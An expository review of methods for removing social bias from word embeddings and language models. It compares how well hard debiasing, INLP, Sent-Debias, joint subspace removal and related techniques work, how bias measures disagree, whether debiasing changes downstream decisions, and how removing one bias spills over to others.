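One was hard debiasing, which subtracts the gender component from every neutral word's vector. The other, GN-GloVe, changes GloVe's training loss to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, which users can then delete. The changed loss also pushes the rest of each neutral word's vector to be perpendicular to the gender direction. Both methods treat a word's bias as its component along the line from "she" to "he".

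### Why stereotyped words stay neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg set aside words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and ranked the others by their bias in ordinary vectors. They took the 500 words most biased towards each gender and had k-means, an algorithm that sees no labels, sort the debiased vectors into two clusters. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and had it predict the original gender bias of the other 4,000. Guessing would give 50% in both tests. The last two rows of the table show how closely a word's original bias correlates with the share of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours:

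| Test | Hard debiasing, before → after | Ordinary GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original bias | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

"Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 and a gender direction $g$, subtraction changes their inner product to

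$$u'\cdot v'=u\cdot v-(u\cdot g)(v\cdot g)$$

The last term is a product of two small numbers, so most similarities barely change. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" both have a component of 0.3 towards the female end, and their cosine similarity is 0.60. "Captain" has a component of 0.3 towards the male end, and its similarity to "nurse" is 0.20. Subtracting the gender components and rescaling lowers the first similarity to 0.56 and raises the second to 0.32, so "nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "captain". The remaining similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" comes from the contexts they share in the training text.

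First names also kept their stereotyped associations. Gonen and Goldberg ran three WEAT tests on each set of debiased vectors, using first names to represent the two genders, and all six associations remained statistically significant. They argued that this kind of bias matters more in practice than a word's distance from "he" or "she". A CV classifier that learns to favour some male-stereotyped words can extend that preference to words with nearby vectors without using an explicitly gendered word.

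The clustering figures somewhat overstate the problem. The words most biased towards women included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", and those most biased towards men included "rookie" and "training camp". To score 50%, the vectors would have to lose some of the ordinary difference in meaning between motherhood and sport. This objection applies less to the result for professions, although professions can also be neighbours because they belong to the same industry.

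### How far later erasure methods answer this

New classifiers could still identify most words' original bias after INLP or retraining on swapped text, so these methods only partly address the criticism.

Nonlinear filters do better. Saillenfest and Lemberger fitted theirs on about half of 21,996 GloVe words, with similar labels. On held-out words, a neural network could then predict gender barely better than chance. If no classifier can beat chance, clusters cannot match gender either, because assigning vectors to clusters is itself a form of classification. A filter that made the vectors fully independent of gender would therefore pass both of Gonen and Goldberg's main tests.

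It would do so by breaking up the neighbourhoods, including those of words that are legitimately similar. "Nurse" and "receptionist", for example, are similar partly because many people in both jobs work in clinics. Saillenfest and Lemberger's filter also lowered the vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity.

### Five methods on three attributes

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods on four language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Three of the methods were INLP, Sent-Debias and further pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with group words swapped. A fourth, dropout, also continues pretraining on Wikipedia, but without the swaps. It randomly sets more of the network's internal values to zero during training, which may interrupt unwanted associations between words.

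The fifth method, Self-Debias, changes only how a model generates text. It prompts the model to write something discriminatory and then lowers the probabilities of the words that this prompt made likely. It does not change the embeddings, so it cannot debias them, and SEAT cannot measure its effect.

These are the results for BERT. The SEAT rows show average effect sizes without their signs, where 0 is ideal. For StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs the ideal is 50:

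| Attribute and benchmark | Original | Swapped text | Dropout | INLP | Sent-Debias | Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, SEAT | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.43 | – |
| Gender, StereoSet | 60.3 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 57.3 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 57.3 | 56.1 | 55.3 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| Race, SEAT | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.61 | – |
| Race, StereoSet | 57.0 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 54.3 |
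| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 62.3 | 56.7 | 59.0 | 68.0 | 62.7 | 56.7 |
| Religion, SEAT | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 | – |
| Religion, StereoSet | 59.7 | 58.4 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| Religion, CrowS-Pairs | 62.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 56.2 |

INLP was the best method for gender on all three benchmarks, but it made all three scores worse for race. Its classifiers were trained on sentences labelled by the group words they contained, and lists of such words work better for gender than for race. Self-Debias was the only method that improved every score available for it, and Meade and colleagues ranked it first.

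Swapped text improved eight of BERT's nine scores, but the results for GPT-2 suggest that the swaps may not be the cause. GPT-2's average SEAT effect size for gender rose from 0.11 to 0.48 with both swapped text and dropout. For race it fell from 0.45 to 0.14 with swapped text and 0.16 with dropout, and for religion from 0.38 to 0.14 and 0.13, respectively. Dropout involves no swaps, so most of these changes probably came from the extra training on Wikipedia that both methods share. A control model given the same training without swaps or dropout would show whether this is correct.

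Debiasing also affected how well the models predicted text. The next table covers the versions debiased for gender. Lower perplexity is better (BERT's values are an approximation), the "sensible words" scores come from StereoSet, and the last column averages the GLUE language tasks after fine-tuning:

| Method | Perplexity, BERT / GPT-2 | Sensible words, BERT / GPT-2 | GLUE, BERT / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
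| Original | 4.5 / 30.2 | 84.2% / 91.0% | 77.7 / 73.0 |
| Swapped text | 4.1 / 35.3 | 83.1% / 90.4% | 77.5 / 74.2 |
| Dropout | 4.2 / 37.4 | 83.0% / 90.4% | 76.3 / 73.2 |
| INLP | 6.2 / 42.5 | 80.6% / 91.6% | 76.8 / 73.1 |
| Sent-Debias | 4.5 / 65.5 | 84.2% / 87.4% | 77.8 / 72.6 |
| Self-Debias | 5.5 / 31.9 | 84.1% / 89.1% | – |

Sent-Debias moved GPT-2's StereoSet score for gender from 62.7 to 56.1, closer to 50 than any other method, but it also more than doubled the perplexity. A model that chose at random would also score 50, so some of the apparent debiasing may just be worse prediction. The GLUE scores hardly changed, and Meade and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning lets a model relearn useful information that debiasing removed. Fine-tuning could also let the model relearn the bias.

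### When bias measures disagree

Many debiasing methods directly reduce the quantity that their developers then report. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, checked several of them with a different measure. For each of $k$ groups, let $s_j$ be the cosine similarity between the average vector of the target words (a profession, for example) and the average vector of the group's words. The measure turns these similarities into shares and adds up their differences from a reference $p_0$, such as equal shares for all groups:

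$$\text{bias}=\left\|\frac{(s_1,\dots,s_k)}{s_1+\dots+s_k}-p_0\right\|_1$$

They applied it before and after debiasing in eight cases:

| Method and attribute | Targeted measure | New measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing (Bolukbasi), gender | 0.050 → 0.041 | 0.011 → 0.004 |
| GN-GloVe, gender | 0.191 → 0.083 | 0.009 → 0.016 |
| Soft debiasing (Manzini), gender | 0.330 → 0.197 | 0.008 → 0.012 |
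| Hard debiasing (Manzini), gender | 0.330 → 0.281 | 0.008 → 0.024 |
| Soft debiasing (Manzini), race | 0.026 → −0.055 | 0.018 → 0.018 |
| Hard debiasing (Manzini), race | 0.026 → 0.005 | 0.018 → 0.023 |
| Soft debiasing (Manzini), religion | 0.253 → 0.126 | 0.023 → 0.024 |
| Hard debiasing (Manzini), religion | 0.253 → 0.217 | 0.023 → 0.074 |

The targeted measure fell every time, but Bommasani and Liang report that bias on their own measure increased for "seven of the eight methods". The eight are combinations of a few methods with different attributes, and in one of the seven the score is unchanged to three decimal places.

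Six of the eight cases also come from Manzini and colleagues, whose measure does not compare groups with each other. A method can therefore lower the measure's score without making a word's similarities to the groups more equal.

The new measure also has a weakness, because it divides the difference between the similarities by their sum. Suppose a profession has a similarity of 0.30 to male words and 0.20 to female words. Its bias is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. If debiasing lowers the similarities to 0.15 and 0.08, the difference shrinks to 0.07, but the bias rises to 0.07/0.23, or 0.30. Some of the increases in the table may have arisen this way. The comparison is good evidence that a lower score on the targeted measure proves little about whether the bias is gone, but weaker evidence that debiasing made the vectors more biased.

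Bommasani and Liang support their measure with employment data. Across the decades of the twentieth century, its scores for professions correlated with American labour statistics at 0.83 for gender and 0.84 for race, whereas the correlations for Manzini and colleagues' measure were −0.65 and −0.90. WEAT reached 0.71 for gender and slightly outperformed Bommasani and Liang's measure on recent data (0.51 against 0.42).

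Measures based on predictions also disagree. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, tested nine models for the same stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in two ways. The first, like CrowS-Pairs, counts how often a model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart. The second measures whether a model is more inclined to infer "Riley is just confused" from "Riley is nonbinary" than from "Riley is cisgender". Training case-sensitive BERT-large on news about the LGBTQ+ community improved the first score from 70.7 to 58.5 but worsened the second from 63.2 to 79.5. Training RoBERTa-base on tweets from the community improved the first from 69.2 to 54.3 but worsened the second from 73.5 to 77.7.

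Across the BERT and RoBERTa models, one score explained at most a third of the variation in the other ($R^2$ = 0.328). Felkner and colleagues also tried eight ways to turn the inferences into a bias score, and most agreed poorly with each other, so the second test is no more reliable a standard than the first. The choice of test sentences can also matter. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a measure of bias in a model's internal representations had correlated strongly with unfair results on a task, but the correlation vanished ($r^2$ = 0.025) when the sentences used to measure the representations came from a different dataset.

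### From vectors to decisions

Employers and content moderators care less about WEAT scores than about who is wrongly rejected. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT scores predict such errors. They made word2vec and fastText vectors more or less biased by removing some sentences from the training text or by moving finished vectors closer together or further apart. They then trained systems on each version to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech, and compared the systems' errors across groups.

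WEAT predicted unfairness best in the pronoun task, which, like WEAT, uses career words. In that task, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. For hate speech in English, WEAT correlated positively with the gender gap in recall (the share of hate speech detected) when the researchers had changed finished vectors, and negatively when they had changed the training text. Spanish systems showed no reliable relationship for bias against women or migrants.

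The choice of vectors also changed the direction of unfairness. Before any debiasing, fastText systems were 10 points more precise on English hate speech against men than against women, while word2vec systems were 4 points more precise on hate speech against women. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out methods that delete a gender direction because, citing Gonen and Goldberg, they expected these to change WEAT scores without changing the systems' decisions.

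Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested Sent-Debias, which does delete such directions. They applied it to RoBERTa at many strengths, including negative ones that add bias, and then fine-tuned the model to predict people's occupations from biographies without pronouns. At every strength, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. The gender gaps across occupations with no debiasing correlated at 0.96 with those at 50 times the normal strength. Even a model fine-tuned from random weights developed nearly the same gaps (correlation 0.93).

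Most of the bias thus seemed to come from the biographies. A 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the classifier's success rate for women relative to men. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as Sent-Debias had for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that relative success rate. Yet balancing the number of men and women in each occupation hardly helped. Steed and colleagues point out that removing some biographies to balance the numbers doesn't change the wording of the others.

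Fine-tuning that changes the encoder can undo earlier debiasing. A company that feeds fixed vectors through a filter into a separate classifier avoids this problem, because the classifier cannot restore what the filter removed. On the same kind of biographies, INLP roughly halved the gap between men and women, while LEACE with a retrained classifier reduced it by only a fifth.

A fixed filter does not guarantee fairer decisions, though. In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied hard and soft debiasing to word2vec, fastText and GloVe vectors, then kept the vectors fixed while training the detectors. They distinguished two faults: flagging harmless posts by women or non-white authors too often, and missing hate speech aimed at women or at Black or Asian people.

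Only word2vec showed statistically significant changes in missed hate speech, and they were for the worse. Before debiasing, the detector missed less hate speech against women than against men, and both methods removed that advantage. Most of the original detectors did not flag harmless posts by women or non-white authors more often than other people's, so there was little such bias to correct. In summarising their results, Sun and colleagues credit hard debiasing with some reduction in bias against authors, but they conclude that debiasing embeddings cannot effectively reduce it.

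Some embedding measures did predict the detectors' behaviour. When MAC improved, the detectors missed relatively less hate speech against Black and Asian people. This is more encouraging than Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' result, but it comes from only three sets of vectors and their debiased versions. In the same dataset, the detectors also missed more hate speech overall when MAC improved.

*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech* (2025) reports that simple methods can narrow the gaps between dialects in a contextual encoder, but that their success again depends heavily on how developers build the training dataset.

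### Tests on newer models

Newer models still encode gender stereotypes in texts that never mention gender. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise gender in sentences with explicit markers, then tested on 160 neutral sentences about professions. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a sentence about a male-dominated job as more male than one about a female-dominated job, so 0.5 means guessing. The AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across six models, with the highest score on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from 2024, and 0.82 on BERT-base. None of the six had been debiased, so the results show the bias that a debiasing method would have to remove, and deleting "he" and "she" from the text would not be enough to remove it.

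Simai and colleagues' filter nearly removed gender information from DeepSeek-LLM-7B's vectors but left clear traces of it in Llama 3.2 1B's.

Leakage is a poor guide to bias in decisions made with commercial embeddings too. In the hiring test by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, the network that used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and original biographies placed 96% of the best men and 47% of the best women in its top 100. Scrubbing the biographies narrowed this gap from 49 points to 15, although the scrubbed vectors still leaked more gender information than any other model's. FastText's scrubbed vectors leaked least but had a wider gap of 19 points. Across all nine embedding models, the correlation between leakage and the gap after scrubbing was about −0.4. One would expect a positive correlation, but nine models are too few to establish a trend.

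Adding an adversary to the scrubbed biographies narrowed the gap for text-embedding-3-large from 15 points to 11, but widened it for text-embedding-3-small from 9 to 25. The adversary may not have caused the widening, because the fairness weight selected for that run was also lower (0.5 instead of 2.0).

Current chatbots can have strong associations that have little effect on their decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight language models to divide 100 points between levels of social status for people with different Chilean surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones. The same models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid who had identical qualifications but different surnames. For five models, including Gemini, the surname's effect was within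 a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, and the other three showed no consistent preference for elite names. The strength of a model's association barely predicted its decisions (correlation 0.20 across the eight models).

These models could weigh the stated qualifications and ignore the name. A classifier trained on embeddings learns what to weigh from past decisions, so if those decisions were biased, the same association could do more harm in the classifier.

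## Whether removing one bias leaves others in place

A method that removes the bias it targets may also change other biases. Debiasing for gender, for instance, could make embeddings more or less fair about race, or change how they treat a document's source. Spillover is any change, for better or worse, in an untargeted bias.

### How removing one direction changes another

The geometry is simplest for a filter that deletes a single direction. Let $g$ and $r$ be vectors of length 1 for gender and race. Ordinary projection turns an embedding $x$ into $x'=x-(x\cdot g)\,g$, so its race component becomes

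$$x'\cdot r=x\cdot r-(x\cdot g)(g\cdot r)$$

If the two directions are perpendicular, $g\cdot r$ is zero and the race component stays as it was. Otherwise it changes, and the change is larger for embeddings with a larger gender component. Suppose $g$ is (1, 0, 0), $r$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and $x$ is (1, 1, 1):

| Removed | Resulting vector | Gender component | Race component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
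| Gender | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gender, then race | (−0.48, 0.36, 1) | −0.48 | 0 |
| Both together | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Removing gender also lowers the race component, from 1.4 to 0.8. But removing race afterwards brings back a gender component of −0.48, because the race direction points partly along the gender direction. Alternating the two removals would eventually eliminate both components, since each further pair of removals leaves 0.36 (the square of $g\cdot r$) of the remainder. Joint removal eliminates both at once by deleting $g$ and the part of $r$ perpendicular to $g$, which is (0, 1, 0) after rescaling.

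Spillover can also make another bias worse. The vector (1, −0.5, 1) has a race component of 0.2. Removing its gender component changes this to −0.4, which is twice as large and has the opposite sign.

Bias directions are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a 2020 thesis, points out that embeddings fit many concepts into few dimensions, so the directions for concepts such as gender, race and sentiment overlap. But small overlaps have little effect. If $g\cdot r$ is 0.1, removing gender shifts the race component by only a tenth of the gender component.

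### Debiasing word vectors one bias at a time

Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022), in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, looked for spillover in word2vec vectors trained on Reddit posts. They applied hard debiasing, which subtracts a bias subspace and then evens out the group words, for gender, race and religion. They measured all three biases with MAC, the average distance between group words and stereotypes, where higher is better. Where the table gives two values, they come from the two possible choices of the other bias:

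| Bias measured | Original | Only another bias removed | Only this bias removed | Another removed first, then this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.695 | 0.654 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.890–0.894 | 0.925 | 0.889–0.892 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.937 | 0.865 |

Debiasing for gender barely changed MAC for race (0.892 to 0.894) or religion (0.859 to 0.857). These small changes are consistent with the subspaces being nearly perpendicular, but don't establish that they are. Removing $g$ changes the inner product of two words by the product of their gender components, so MAC for religion would change much only if pairs such as "mosque" and "violent" both had sizeable gender components. Rises and falls for different pairs also cancel in the average. Cheng, Ge and Liu attribute the stable scores to word lists that do not overlap.

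The last column is harder to explain. Race debiasing raised MAC to 0.925 when applied to the original vectors, but when applied after gender debiasing it reached only 0.892, no better than at the start. This doesn't match the projection example with $g$ and $r$, where the bias removed last disappears completely and the one removed earlier partly returns.

In a follow-up on the same vectors, *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (Cheng, Kim and Liu, 2022) found the same reversed pattern with three biases. The study removed religious bias first, then racial bias, then gender bias. The religion score kept its full improvement, at 0.937, while the race score ended at 0.888, slightly worse than before any debiasing.

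Cheng, Ge and Liu suggest that successive removals cancel because the subspaces point in opposite directions. Opposite directions cannot be the reason in ordinary projection, which deletes a whole line. Since $g$ appears twice in the formula, replacing it with $-g$ changes nothing. They also plotted the subspaces as planes in three dimensions and observed that the planes intersect, but any two non-parallel planes in three dimensions intersect.

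The gender score was 0.654 when either race or religion bias had been removed first, and 0.655 when both had. This suggests that overlap between particular biases did not cause the loss, since different overlaps should have caused different losses. The cause may be a step common to every first round of hard debiasing, such as rescaling the vectors to length 1, which would change the subspace that PCA finds in the next round. A simple test would be to rescale the vectors without debiasing them and then remove gender bias.

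A developer who debiases embeddings for one attribute after another may remove less bias than expected. After gender debiasing alone, each of the top five analogies for "man" and "woman" paired both with the same word. After religion debiasing followed by gender debiasing, the top five included "man is to chairman as woman is to secretary".

### Removing several biases together

Joint debiasing avoids the question of order. Cheng, Ge and Liu put the components of all three subspaces into a single larger subspace and removed that. Cheng, Kim and Liu instead looked for the one direction $u$ that lies closest to all the subspaces. If $v_{ik}$ is component $k$ of the subspace for bias $i$, their method, JoSEC, chooses

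$$\hat u=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\sum_i\sum_k (u\cdot v_{ik})^2$$

and removes only $\hat u$. In the example with $g$ and $r$, $\hat u$ lies halfway between them. Removing it from (1, 1, 1) leaves (−0.2, 0.4, 1), with a gender component of −0.2 and a race component of 0.2. Most of both biases is gone, but a single direction cannot remove two biases completely unless they share it. These are the MAC scores for the approaches:

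| Removed | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.623 | 0.892 | 0.859 |
| Religion, then race, then gender | 0.656 | 0.888 | 0.937 |
| Race, then religion, then gender | 0.654 | 0.929 | 0.868 |
| All components together | 0.794 | 0.880 | 0.930 |
| One shared direction (JoSEC) | 0.703 | 0.914 | 0.917 |

Both joint methods had a higher total than either sequence. The combined subspace had the highest total but left race slightly below its original score, a drop that was not statistically significant. Cheng, Kim and Liu did not compare JoSEC with the combined subspace.

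The formula that Cheng, Ge and Liu print subtracts each component separately, which removes any shared part twice. In the example, it would turn (1, 1, 1) into (−0.84, −0.12, 1), leaving components of −0.84 for gender and −0.6 for race. Making the directions perpendicular before subtracting prevents this.

Adding the subspaces together made the vectors worse on gender (0.598) and race (0.870). Cheng, Kim and Liu conclude that the biases are related nonlinearly. A more mundane explanation is that the sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary. PCA could return $g$ or $-g$ for the same bias, so $g+r$ and $-g+r$ would be equally valid sums, although they are quite different directions.

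The improvement in MAC also had little practical effect. When Cheng, Kim and Liu used JoSEC's vectors in a toxic-comment detector, the detector's gender bias score fell from 1.27 to 1.22, while its scores for race and religion each rose by 0.02.

Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020), in *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings*, took a different approach and moved the group words instead of the neutral ones. Their SoftWEAT shifts the words for a group, along with their nearest neighbours, away from the traits that WEAT links to them. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how far. They warn that moving "male" away from science can bring it closer to "aggressive". Something like this may have happened with FastText vectors, where the average WEAT effect size fell at first and then rose again:

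| FastText vectors | $\lambda=0.4$ | $\lambda=0.6$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Race | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Religion | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The original score for religion was 0.60, so even the strongest setting reduced bias overall. A stricter version, HardWEAT, brings all the scores to exactly zero by rearranging the words to satisfy the test, with the group words spaced evenly around a circle. On one list of word pairs, the GloVe vectors' agreement with human judgements of similarity fell from 76.0 to 63.4.

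Conceptor debiasing also handles several biases at once. It builds a matrix that dampens the directions along which each word list varies, and combines the matrices for different biases with a logical "or". In Popović and colleagues' tests, it usually left more bias than SoftWEAT did at full strength. But Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'*, preferred it to SoftWEAT and hard debiasing. They used three bias measures instead of one, but removed only religious bias, so their comparison does not show how removing one bias affects others.

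### Spillover in a toxicity classifier

The picture changes when the developer debiases a classifier instead of the vectors. Cheng, Ge and Liu trained a small network to detect toxic comments from sentence embeddings. To debias it, they penalised the network during training if its error rates for comments about one group strayed too far from its overall error rates. The bias scores add up these differences for false alarms and missed toxic comments, so lower is better:

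| Classifier debiased for | Gender bias | Race bias | Religion bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.4 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
| Gender | 5.5 | 47.8 | 26.5 |
| Race | 7.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 |
| Religion | 11.3 | 66.5 | 26.4 |

Debiasing for gender lowered the bias scores for gender, race and religion, and it reduced religious bias almost as much as debiasing for religion did. Debiasing for religion slightly raised the scores for gender and race. Cheng, Ge and Liu describe the biases as positively correlated because the total score fell each time, but when they debiased for religion, the entire fall came from the religion score.

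They also trained classifiers for two or all three biases at once. These results use a different score and are comparable only with each other. The classifier for all three had the lowest total bias score. Yet the classifier that targeted only race and religion had the lowest gender score, 4.4, compared with 5.7 for the one that targeted all three, so spillover mattered as much as the choice of target.

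The embeddings never changed, so the geometry of bias directions does not explain these results. One possible reason is that many comments mention several identities, so a network that stops associating words about women with toxicity also makes fewer errors on comments about Black women. This would not explain why the results for religion differ.

### Spillover in generative models

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, searched for spillover on a larger scale. They applied four methods to ten generative models with one to seven billion parameters, all released by 2024. Two of the methods project a bias direction out of the model's internal vectors, one at a single layer and the other at the last five. The third, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes to the prompt. They applied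 each method to each model four times, targeting gender, profession, race or religion, and measured all four biases after each of the 160 interventions.

The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6% of the interventions. Of the 480 tests on the other biases, 31.5% showed significant harm. Targeting race, for example, lowered the score for profession by 3.2 points on average.

The score, ICAT, combines bias with coherence. From StereoSet it takes $\text{LMS}$, the percentage of items on which the model prefers a sensible sentence to an unrelated one, and $\text{SS}$, the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype:

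$$\text{ICAT}=\text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

Suppose a model has an $\text{LMS}$ of 90 and an $\text{SS}$ of 60 for both gender and religion, which gives an ICAT of 72 for each. Debiasing for gender lowers $\text{LMS}$ to 80 on both and moves $\text{SS}$ for gender to 55. The ICAT for gender is still 72, although half of the bias is gone. The ICAT for religion falls to 64 because $\text{LMS}$ fell, even though the model is no more biased about religion. Some of the reported harm may therefore be a loss of coherence rather than an increase in bias.

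Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations among the untargeted biases. Chand and colleagues suggest that models entangle religion with other attributes, but they point out that the test is small. It has only 78 items on religion, so a single item moves $\text{SS}$ by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 points for each of the 976 items on race.

Three of the four methods also failed to reduce the bias they targeted in most runs. They lowered the target's stereotype score in only 35 to 45% of runs, compared with 72.5% for BiasEdit. These results are stronger evidence that crude interventions disturb a model in many places than that successfully reducing one bias must worsen another. None of the 160 runs removed a random direction as a control, so the results don't show how much harm any disturbance of the same size would do.

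*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, from August 2026, reports that debiasing models only for gender and race mostly reduced other biases too. Its method fine-tunes a model to make similar predictions for different groups. The researchers tested five models related to BERT on seven other categories of CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 is ideal. Of the 35 scores, 26 moved closer to 50 and nine moved further away. BERT's score went from 71.4 to 43.8 for religion and from 67.9 to 45.2 for sexual orientation, but it rose from 55.2 to 63.2 for age.

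The paper takes this as a sign that different social biases are probably connected inside the models. However, only seven of the ten targeted scores moved closer to 50, about the same proportion as for the untargeted ones. If the fine-tuning acted on something that gender and race share with the other categories, the targeted scores would probably have improved more reliably. It may instead have weakened the models' preferences in general, which also moves scores towards 50.

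Some methods aim to reduce biases beyond those they are trained on. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model has to recognise a stereotype, imagine someone who defies it and describe that person in detail. After Llama 3.1 8B had learned the techniques from examples about gender alone, all five also reduced its bias in other categories. The largest reduction was 14.8, which the paper gives both as a percentage and as percentage points. This transfer is plausible because the instructions don't depend on gender, but an encoder that outputs only a vector cannot follow them.

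Shared parts inside a model could also produce spillover. *I CAN Debias* (2026) identifies neurons that help generative models give unbiased answers and tests their role by switching them off. Of the neurons found for each category, those found with gender questions had the largest effect on answers about other groups, especially in Mistral-7B.

A method that reduces some biases can fail on another, even when it targets that bias directly. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) compares two ways of choosing which internal features to change. Choosing the features that contributed most to the model's answers reduced gender and race bias by 6 to 34% but raised education bias by 75.5%. Choosing features by correlation reduced education bias by 30.7%. Correcting several biases at once may therefore require a different method for each.

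None of these experiments on language models measured distances between embeddings. The two projection methods Chand and colleagues used come closest to debiasing embeddings, because they alter the same kind of internal vectors that developers pool into text embeddings. But a retriever compares those vectors directly, while a generative model processes them further before choosing a word, so the size of the spillover could differ considerably.

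### Groups defined by two attributes

Removing gender bias and race bias separately can leave a bias against Black women untouched. Take four groups of equal size and embeddings with a single number:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| White | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an embedding coordinate averages 1 for Black women and White men and −1 for Black men and White women, and the four groups are the same size. Women and men then both average 0, as do Black and White people, so LEACE, a linear filter that equalises group averages, would change nothing if it had separate labels for gender and race. But Black women average 1 while everyone else averages −1/3, so a linear classifier can still predict better than chance who is a Black woman. Giving LEACE a single label with four values, one for each combination of gender and race, would fix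 this because it would equalise all four averages.

Using combined groups as labels, such as women of one race and religion, can require a linear filter to delete more directions than using separate labels. With two genders, three races and three religions, separate labels require it to delete at most five directions (one for gender and two each for race and religion), while the 18 combined groups can require 17. Some combined groups are also small. If 10% of texts concern one race, 5% one religion and half concern women, and the three are independent, only 25 texts in 10,000 concern women of that race and religion, which is too few for a very reliable average.

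Real embeddings don't simply add gender and race together. Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, found that embeddings represent Black women as less feminine than White women and less Black than Black men. A gender direction estimated mainly from texts about White women might therefore capture less of the bias that Black women face. Some stereotypes apply only to a combination of gender and race. Cheng, Kim and Liu give the example of "hair weaves", which people associate with African American women but not with women or African Americans in general.

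*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) says that relatively few papers try to remove such biases. It credits the earliest attempt to *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021), which it says showed that methods based on independent groups are "prone to gerrymandering". That is, they can look fair for each attribute while treating some combinations unfairly, as in the table.

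*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022), which introduced the trained filter FaRM, tries both approaches. One version penalises information about each attribute separately, and the other merges the attributes into one label. The paper reports that removing several attributes thoroughly also helps to prevent leakage about the combined groups. This is consistent with the example of the four groups, because a filter that deletes more than the minimum can also remove information about combinations, although using separate labels does not guarantee that it will.

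JoSEC needs no word lists for the combined groups. Cheng, Kim and Liu tested it on six such groups, formed from two genders and three American ethnic groups, and it raised MAC more than debiasing with a subspace built from first names typical of each group. JoSEC's direction was closer to the one estimated from such names than the gender or race subspace was, but most of the similarities were near zero. The name lists are short, so either estimate could be poor.

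The toxicity classifier that Cheng, Ge and Liu debiased for all three attributes still made uneven errors on combined groups. It wrongly flagged harmless comments about Black men more often than those about Black people or about men, and harmless comments about White men more often than those about White people or about men. Comments that mentioned such combinations were also toxic more often in the training data, and the classifier appeared to exaggerate this difference.

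### Transfer between languages

Spillover is welcome when a developer has word lists in only one language. Suppose that gender has the direction $g_{\text{en}}$ in English texts and $g_{\text{de}}$ in German ones, with a cosine similarity of $c$. If a German embedding's bias lies entirely along $g_{\text{de}}$, removing the English direction leaves a fraction

$$1-c^2$$

of it. At $c=0.9$ only 19% remains, but at $c=0.5$ it is 75%. Transfer therefore depends on how similarly the model represents the two languages.

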